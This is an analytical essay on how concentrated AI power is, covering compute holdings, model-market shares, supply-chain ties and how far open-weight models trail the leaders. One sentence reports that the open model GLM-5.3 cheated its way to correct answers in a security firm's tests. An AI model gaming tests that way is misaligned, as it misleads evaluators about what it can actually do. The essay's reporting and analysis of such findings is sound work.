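The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. As a rival, OpenAI might have had reasons to misstate that number, so the model allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Capacity also matches spending less closely for Anthropic. It reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet the memo implies it had almost three-quarters as much power capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it relies heavily on chips designed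 by Amazon and Google.

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta involve much more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running. Google's finance chief said about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business. The model assumes that DeepMind's products accounted for around 35% of that half, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million, but its true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. Meta also needs large numbers of chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users, and Epoch AI says its estimate of how Meta divides its chips is rough.

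The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain, because most of the company's chips were in two large data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Even so, the documentation gives a median of 635,000, while the announcement gives 615,000.

### What share of the world's compute is that?

The five medians sum to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share is therefore about 31% of the computing power sold, and about 38% or 51% of the computing power in operation, depending on the installation time.

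The simple division seems to overstate how much the installation delay alone affects the answer, because the estimates for DeepMind and Meta already assume that some of their parents' chips were waiting for installation. If installation took six months everywhere, those two would have had fewer working chips, and the five developers would have used about 47% of the 12 million. If every chip sold was already running, the two would have had more, and the share would be about 36% of the 20 million. These are rough calculations that hold the other inputs fixed.

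The uncertainty about each developer matters more. The five would have used 27% of 16 million H100-equivalents if all were at the bottom of their ranges, and 55% if all were at the top. All five are unlikely to be at the same end, so Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably had less than half seems right. The rest presumably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, scientific work, and systems that choose advertisements and videos.

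### Could two developers use most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

$$s(t)=0.20\times\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

After two and a half years the share is about 41%, and after five years it is about 84% (Epoch AI says roughly 80%). It would pass 100% after about five years and seven months, so the growth rates have to change before then.

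The assumptions were plausible when Epoch AI published them in May 2026. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold in each of the previous two years. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Each dollar also buys more computing power as chips improve.

But small changes in the growth rates have large effects. If the two developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have 43% after five years. If they started at 15% and still grew fourfold, they would have 63%.

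The projection also requires everyone else's growth to slow. If the world's stock triples each year and the two leaders' compute quadruples, all other users' compute would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.28-fold in the fifth. These users include Google and Meta, which have plenty of money and their own reasons to want chips. Google would have to keep renting or selling more of its capacity to competitors while its own laboratory fell behind. It might do so if it were paid enough, but I doubt it would for five years.

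Money is another limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI-related capital investments in 2026, some of it for power contracts and data-centre leases rather than chips. Epoch AI thinks that total capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

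As long as the two developers use only a fifth of the world's compute, they can grow by taking a larger share of what others build. Once they use most of it, they can quadruple their compute only if the world's stock quadruples too. That would require capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of present world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. Some lock-in scenarios predict such an acceleration, so if compute kept growing at this pace into the 2030s, that would be much better evidence for them than the growth so far.

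Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt for computing systems and data centres that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the underlying investment plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most lenders wanted a larger company to cover part of their losses if the payments stopped. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion for chips without that protection, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected loan.

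Physical constraints could still slow the growth of computing capacity. The Morningstar interview *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that a company can sign a contract for capacity long before the site has power and permits, and mentions growing local opposition to data centres.

Demand may also fall short. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many of them did, Anthropic might have to stop expanding long before it ran out of chips to rent.

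### Owning, renting and controlling

OpenAI and Anthropic might own little of the world's compute even if they came to use 84% of it. Control, meaning the practical ability to start, stop or redirect the work, can be split between the owner of the chips and the tenant. The owner decides who may rent the chips and when to end the arrangement, and the tenant decides what to run on them in the meantime.

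Anthropic uses some chips that it doesn't own, under a complicated financing deal. Epoch AI describes a company created to borrow money, buy more than a gigawatt of Google-designed systems, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. That company plans only to collect rent on the chips. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment, and Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Other companies own the buildings, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the firm renting the buildings defaults.

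SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is a clearer case of one developer renting from another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion through May 2029, although either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Colossus 1 alone has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX still owns those chips, but the deal gave the use of them to a competitor of its own AI laboratory.

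SpaceX may have had a mundane reason for renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of delays in the connection and mismatched chips. A site that was awkward for SpaceX's own model, Grok, could still earn a lot of rent.

SpaceX kept most of its capacity. By the middle of 2026 it had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly 1.1 million of them remained available to SpaceXAI. SpaceX has since agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, for $920 million a month from October 2026.

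### Does the landlord gain leverage?

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that the company asked for the short term and that if compute became very scarce "we might need it back at some point" (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. An owner who can withdraw a large part of a rival's compute at 90 days' notice has some power over that rival, even if the owner never uses it.

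The companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company has told the US securities regulator. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give 90 days' notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. At the full rate, three months' rent would be about $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

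Those payments also make SpaceX dependent on Anthropic. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. SpaceX told the regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips because compute was scarce.

During a shortage, SpaceX has the upper hand because it can replace Anthropic more easily than Anthropic can replace the chips. In May, Epoch AI noted that rental prices had risen by about 30% during 2026, which favours owners. If data-centre construction overtook demand, SpaceX would have expensive chips and few other customers for them, and Anthropic could ask for a lower rent or leave.

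Anthropic also rents from other companies, which limits what any one provider can demand and protects Anthropic if one cuts it off. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts its minimum commitments at about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, so leaving these providers would be costly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which could eventually make it less dependent on them.

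I think these deals look more like mutual dependence than domination. They are also weak evidence against the companies involved already pursuing exclusive access to advanced AI, since a company with that aim would have a strong reason to keep scarce chips from rivals. The evidence is weak because the SpaceX agreements are short and Musk has said why he might want to end them. It would be much stronger evidence the other way if a chip owner refused a profitable renewal in order to cripple a competitor, or made a customer change its policies as a condition of keeping access.

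### What could happen without changing the numbers

Estimating chip stocks is a good way to detect large new sites. Colossus 2 uses so much power and so many chips that company filings and satellite images reveal its approximate size. A project on that scale in a new building would be hard to keep secret for long.

These estimates are much less useful for detecting changes in how existing chips are used. Estimates of DeepMind's use range from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. If Google's leaders moved half a million H100-equivalents to a project that only a few people knew about, the number Google owns would not change, and the estimate of DeepMind's use might not either. Epoch AI says that a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents, twice that amount, could run dozens of training runs as large as GPT-4's at the same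 time.

Epoch AI also does not measure how heavily the chips are used, and a developer with fewer chips may use them better. It cautions that the five developers with the most compute may not have the best models. Finding out whether one of them is gaining a lead requires testing what the models can do.

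## Market data: prices, entry, shares and ties between firms

The number of companies building language models has multiplied since 2024, and prices have fallen sharply. Yet two companies receive 86% of what businesses pay for direct access to those models. Both can be true, because a company can enter a market without winning much of it.

### More developers and lower prices

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

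Many of those models may be poor, so the brief also tracks which developers offer the best value. Its AI Economic Frontier is a line through the best model available at each price. The number of developers on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and they now include large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. A developer usually stays on the frontier for only a few months before another offers a better model or a lower price.

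Developers charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. The OECD's price index adjusts for quality, so a much better model at last year's price counts as a price cut. The index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which means the price of a given level of performance roughly halved each year.

Customers' bills may still rise because AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

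Falling prices are also weaker evidence of competition than they look, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its prices too. Suppose a monopolist loses $\varepsilon$% of its sales whenever it raises its price by 1%. If each unit costs $c$ to supply, its most profitable price is

$$p=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}\,c$$

With a demand elasticity of $\varepsilon=3$, a monopolist charges one and a half times its cost, so an 80% fall in cost leads to an 80% fall in price. Better chips and software have made AI models cheaper to run, so some of the measured price fall would probably have happened even under a monopoly. The turnover among the developers offering the best value is harder to explain without competition.

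### Who gets the money

The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures publishes a yearly survey of American businesses. In this survey, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe Anthropic is winning.

The estimate covers spending through APIs, the connections that let a company's own software send work to a model. Menlo based it on a survey rather than on invoices. In November 2025 it asked 495 decision-makers how much of their AI work each model did, gave more weight to larger users, and compared the results with any financial figures the developers had published.

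Economists often summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares:

$$\text{HHI}=s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots+s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It runs from nearly 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which produce an index of 2,600. Because shares are squared, a firm with 40% adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10%.

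For the three leaders in 2025, the sum is

$$40^2+27^2+21^2=1{,}600+729+441=2{,}770$$

The other developers shared the remaining 12%. They would add almost nothing to the index if they were all tiny, and 144 points if they were one company, so the full index was between 2,770 and 2,914. The market was about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal firms.

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. They presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that the authorities were still using these guidelines in July 2026. The model market would also have counted as highly concentrated under the previous threshold of 2,500. But the authorities use the threshold to decide which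 mergers to examine, and a company breaks no law if it pushes a market past the threshold by winning customers.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, has newer figures:

| Share of business spending on model APIs | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 31% | 12% | 5% |
| HHI from the three named firms | 2,693 | 2,770 | 4,067 |

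OpenAI lost the lead to Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, but the market was highly concentrated in both years. The small rise in the concentration index over those two years means little, because the 2023 figure leaves out almost a third of the market. The rise since 2025 is much too large for the missing firms to explain. Google also lost more than half its share in about a year, so a large company can lose its place quickly even as the market becomes more concentrated.

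### Another investor, another winner

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI led instead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on a survey of 100 executives at some of the world's largest companies. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google.

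Each investor found that the company it had backed was ahead, which is suspicious, but the surveys also covered different buyers. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that sell AI coding tools, which buy huge numbers of tokens and often prefer Anthropic's models. Menlo's estimates include applications built by start-ups. Both surveys still describe a highly concentrated market. A company with a 56% share adds 3,136 points to the index by itself.

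Other data from 2026, which Marshall (2026) compares in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, are just as divided. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in early September for the first time since February 2024. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, found in August that 43.8% of the American businesses it tracks were paying Anthropic and 39.8% OpenAI. (Those percentages can't be used to calculate the HHI, because many businesses pay both.) In VentureBeat's survey, 33% of companies named OpenAI's platform as their main one for running agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's.

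None of these sources covers the whole market. Large companies often buy models through negotiated contracts or cloud providers, spending that does not pass through OpenRouter or, in many cases, Ramp. The leader in VentureBeat's survey has changed repeatedly as different people responded. The evidence that a few companies receive most of the money is therefore much stronger than the evidence for which of them is first.

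### Why entry barely moves the index

If the 38 developers who joined the OECD's count equally split the 5% of spending that didn't go to the three leaders in Menlo's data, each would have about 0.13% of the market, and all 38 together would add less than one point to the index. So the number of developers can grow fivefold while the index stays above 4,000.

Low prices also keep the newcomers' revenue down. According to Menlo's 2026 survey, open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens that businesses used but received only 4% of the spending. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the average prices behind these figures, which are $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Those prices imply a share of spending of

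$$\frac{0.19\times0.13}{0.19\times0.13+0.81\times0.70}\approx 4.2\%$$

which matches the survey. Open models' share of use had risen from 11% a year earlier, while their share of spending had fallen from 6%.

How concentrated the model market looks depends on whether one counts tokens or dollars. Tokens better measure how much work would be disrupted if a supplier disappeared, while dollars show who can afford the next generation of chips. I would give more weight to dollars when judging power, although open models matter as an alternative that limits what the leaders can charge.

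Leadership among open models changed even faster. In late 2025 Meta's Llama was still the most widely adopted open model among businesses, according to Menlo, and Chinese models accounted for only about a tenth of businesses' open-model use. By September 2026, 89% of spending on open models went to Chinese developers, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi, and 7% went to Llama. The earlier figures measure use and the later ones measure spending, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large change.

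### Can a newcomer still challenge the leaders?

Contestability is how easily a new or smaller firm can challenge a leading one. The OECD considers it more important than the number of firms in a market at a given moment. Customers may be better served in a market with two sellers, if they can leave quickly, than in a market with ten sellers they can't leave.

Many customers have prepared to switch providers. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the share of companies using or testing models from at least three families rose from 68% to 81% in less than a year. Anthropic has been a successful challenger, rising from 12% to 55%, but its backers include Amazon and Google, so its rise doesn't show that a company without rich partners could do the same.

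But switching may be getting harder. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising, and that some companies keep OpenAI's older models because they adopted them early and the models still work well enough. Agents could make switching harder still. A company that lets agents act on its files and accounts needs software to control which agents exist and what each can access. Replacing a model is fairly easy if the company controls that software, but much harder if the model's developer does. In VentureBeat's survey, 26% of companies expected a model's developer to run the software for them by the end of 2026, and 33% expected to combine the developer's software with someone else's.

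The OECD also worries that as agents gain access to more of a company's systems, customers may prefer to buy both the model and its security from one large supplier. Developers might also give their most capable models only to selected partners. These changes could make the market less contestable even while prices for ordinary models kept falling.

### Why economists don't read market power from concentration

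Market power is the ability to charge more, or offer worse terms, than competition would allow. Until the 1970s many economists thought they could infer it from the number and size of the firms in an industry. Most have since abandoned that approach, for reasons Akimitsu (2026) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence*.

High concentration can result from competition. The index rises when customers move to a company that has built a better product, which benefits them, but it also rises when a company pays distributors to refuse its rivals' products, which harms them. Menlo attributes Anthropic's growth largely to its models' strength in programming, where the company had an estimated 54% of the market in 2025. If that is right, much of the rise in concentration so far reflects customers choosing what they think is the best product.

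The index also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites research showing that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally, because national chains opened branches that competed with existing local shops. Menlo's figures cover business spending on APIs but leave out chatbot subscriptions, and a survey of American companies is weak evidence of what people buy in China.

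An economist looking for market power in AI would want to know each developer's profit on an extra token, how its sales change when it raises a price, and whether it makes it hard for customers to leave. Developers rarely publish their profit on an extra token. Google's fall from 21% to 9% is some evidence on how hard it is to leave, since it suggests that many customers could reduce their use of a large supplier within a year.

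### A map of who deals with whom

Sales figures leave out most of the connections between AI companies, such as investments, partnerships and chip supply. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map these connections in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news about 36 model providers and collected over 13,000 public documents. A language model then read each document twice and recorded who was dealing with whom and how. When the researchers checked 50 of these records by hand, 45 were fully correct, four had sources they could no longer open, and one described a finished deal as proposed.

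After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 ties. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. Among companies alone, the top tenth hold 80% of the ties, and the Gini coefficient is 0.835. This measure of inequality is 0 when all members have the same number and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything.

The same network has an HHI of only about 200 on the scale used above. This is compatible with the Gini coefficient, which reflects the gap between a few dozen companies that appear very often and thousands that appear once or twice. The HHI is high only if one or a few companies hold a large part of the total. The network is most concentrated in chips and computing, where the HHI is about 540, followed by models, at about 360.

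Counts of ties are a poor substitute for market shares, because Cen and colleagues count a relationship once for every month in which documents mention it, regardless of its value. A small company's trial of a chatbot can count as much as a $250 billion contract. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI counts 48 times because the press mentioned it in 48 different months. Famous companies therefore have more ties partly because they are mentioned more often. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

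Starting from 36 model providers also skews the map. The researchers searched by name for the companies on their starting list, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, while others, such as TSMC, AMD and Oracle, appear only where a search for another company turned them up. Two data-centre builders that deal mainly with each other might not appear at all. This method would make the starting companies look central even if ties were spread fairly evenly across the industry, so the 80% figure is not a reliable measure of the whole industry.

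Cen and colleagues also find that concentration has risen as the network has grown. After falling during 2023, the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share both trended upwards to June 2026. The researchers suggest that the largest companies are adding ties faster than the edge of the network is expanding. But the arrival of many small companies could produce the same trend. Imagine ten companies with ten ties each, joined by 90 newcomers with one tie each:

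| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 100 |
| Share of ties held by the top tenth | 10% | 53% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.43 |
| HHI | 1,000 | 302 |

Two measures show a steep rise in inequality, even though the original companies gained nothing. The HHI falls because the biggest company now has a smaller share of the total. The real network changed in a similar way. Cen and colleagues list the inverse of the HHI among their rising measures of concentration, but by their own definition a higher inverse means that ties are spread among more companies. Their data therefore show a widening gap between companies at the centre of the network and those at its edge, but don't establish whether the central companies are gaining control over the industry.

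### Money that comes back

The map is more useful for finding circular financing, in which a company's money returns to it through the companies it invests in. Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends all of it renting the provider's computers. The provider reports $1 billion of new revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the start-up later finds customers, this was an ordinary investment that succeeded, but if it doesn't, the provider loses both the revenue from the start-up and the value of its stake.

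Oracle took part in a $270 million funding round for the developer Cohere in 2023, and Cohere trains its models on Oracle's cloud. Nvidia invested in xAI, whose Colossus site runs on Nvidia chips. In a longer loop, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

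It is easy to read too much into such loops. Microsoft's $1.5 billion could cover less than 1% of what OpenAI promised to spend, and the map does not show that the same money went all the way around the loop. Cen and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate what the data contain and do not estimate how common loops are. Press reports can also be wrong about amounts. In February 2026, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion.

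Suppliers have financed their customers before. In the late 1990s the telecoms equipment maker Lucent lent its customers billions, and lost much of the money when those customers failed. Circular financing could entrench today's leaders by giving their favoured partners cheap financing and early access to chips, but it could also bring several of them down together if demand disappoints. So it is better evidence that these companies depend on each other than that their position will last.

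### Concentration by layer

Much of the disagreement between the OECD's figures and the revenue shares disappears once one separates the layers of the industry. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for several of them, and Menlo's spending shares provide a second figure for models:

| Layer | HHI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by use | about 1,150 | Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 |
| Models, by spending | at least 4,067 | Menlo's survey, September 2026 |
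| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Revenue, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | Three suppliers, 2025 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | TSMC's 90% share, 2025 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | ASML is the only maker |

Akimitsu argues that public debate focuses on models, the least concentrated layer, and neglects the physical inputs. This argument is persuasive about packaging and chip-printing machines, but less so about models. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can pick a cheap model for each task, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about two-thirds of their use in July. But the model layer is about as concentrated as the market for high-bandwidth memory when measured by business spending.

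The layers also differ in how quickly a leader can lose its place. A model developer can fall behind within months, while a company trying to replace ASML would need many years and a large network of specialised suppliers. The OECD finds the strongest structural risks in chips and cloud computing, where building is expensive and slow. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. Ownership of the finished chips is spread among several hyperscalers, but nearly all of them buy from the same few suppliers.

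Vertical integration, in which one company works in several layers, connects the stable layers to the fast-moving ones. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Such a company can give its own products better terms, or include AI in software that customers already use. Model developers are now moving into applications too. Menlo estimates that sales of their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew to $10 billion. This raised their share of that market from less than a quarter to about 70%. Some of the companies they overtook buy models from them, so a developer can raise its competitors' costs.

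### From market power to political power

Market data can show who has money to spend on political influence and whom others rely on. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and a motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. This is a reason to watch the leading AI companies' revenue, although revenue alone does not show that any of them has begun to do this.

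In one economic lock-in scenario, AI companies come to provide most government revenue. Menlo estimates that businesses spend a total of about $177 billion a year on using AI. Even if the US government took all of it, that would cover only about 3% of federal revenue, which is more than $5 trillion. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, since the change isn't expected until the 2030s, but the spending grew more than fivefold in a year and is worth following.

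Broad sales also count slightly against exclusive access, because a company that sells its latest models to thousands of businesses is not keeping them for a few insiders. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time. But sales data don't show who has access to models that a company has never sold, and those models matter most to the scenario.

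China's dominance in gallium, a metal that some chips require, is the clearest case in these data of a market position turning into political leverage. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely matter to chipmakers, but they cannot make those chips without it. A government that controls such an input can therefore threaten to cut off supply, and no foreign competition authority can break up its position.

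Governments also have powers over companies that market shares don't measure. Cen and colleagues rank organisations by how far up the supply chain they are. TSMC is at the top, while US federal agencies and the US military are near the bottom because they mostly buy what others make. Yet the US government can block TSMC's customers from exporting their chips. The ranking omits this regulatory power because it counts only supply relationships. Spending data have a similar gap, since they record sales to an army and to a bank alike as revenue, even if the army's contract lets the developer decide how soldiers may use the model.

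## Capability tests: how far ahead the leaders are

A company can win most of a market with a model only slightly better than its rivals'. If the rivals are a few months behind, they can still defend computers against the leader's tools, inspect its products and sell a government an alternative. Three developers at about the same level probably check one another better than twenty developers could check one that was years ahead. Lock-in scenarios therefore depend more on the size of the lead, and whether it is growing or shrinking, than on the number of firms.

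The leading public models were close together in October 2026 scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

### From scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is hard to say what five extra points would let an attacker or a defender do, so researchers often convert scores into time. They take the trailing model's score, find the first date on which a leading model reached it, and count the days since then. If $F(s)$ is the best score of any leading model by date $s$, and the trailing model scores $x$, its lag on date $t$ is

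$$\text{lag}(t)=t-\min\{s:F(s)\ge x\}$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight models and the leaders with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

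How far open-weight models lag the frontier depends on the day of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. Measuring only on release days therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

Similar lags in days can also correspond to very different gaps in points. Ergo trailed Kimi by 84 days and 14 points, while Kimi trailed the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, by 93 days and 31 points. A point may not mean the same thing at every level of the scale. The lag in days measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

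The lag depends on the benchmark. Kimi was level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index but two points ahead of it on the Artificial Analysis score that Willison quotes. Only Opus 5.5 had a higher Artificial Analysis score.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open models lag are also rough estimates of how far China lags. These estimates would overstate China's lag if a Chinese company had a better closed model.

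On tests of general ability, open models trail the best closed models by three or four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the comparison for the first months of 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found a gap of 8 points, about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

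Open models are further behind at breaking into computers, a skill that matters more for the coup scenarios. In October 2026, Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. It was four months behind on narrow tasks that each require one skill, but seven months behind at carrying out long attacks on simulated networks by itself. The long attacks are closer to what a plotter would need.

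The lag may be longer still on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, and the test's own questions can end up in the training data. Either would make open models look better than they are. The private benchmarks may also measure skills in which open models are weaker.

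A model can also score well by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 did so.

It is hard to find a trend in these measurements. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds that the lag peaked at nearly ten months with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at its smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and shows it growing afterwards. The two analyses use different tests, but their starting points also matter, even though they are only a month apart. One strong release can cut the lag by months, so the lag will seem to shrink if measured from just before that release and grow if measured from just after. AISI's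 figures do point to a narrowing on cyber tasks, from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 to four to seven months for GLM-5.2. None of these series shows the leaders' public models moving out of their followers' reach.

A model half a year behind the leaders can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders can use the same model, but they may miss flaws that only a better one would find.

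### Project Glasswing

All of these lags compare models that outsiders can use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which most outsiders could not use. It broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic published a 244-page description of the new model without putting it on sale, which it had never done before.

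Anthropic's reason was security. Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how, instead of releasing the model publicly, the company gave it to organisations responsible for important software so that they could fix that software first. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the initiative began with nearly 50 partners and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

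There are good grounds for believing the stated reason. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that checking and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them, which is a reason for wanting a head start. Willison, a programmer with no part in the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic also shared the model with Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, and it would have been unlikely to do so if it wanted exclusive access for its own advantage.

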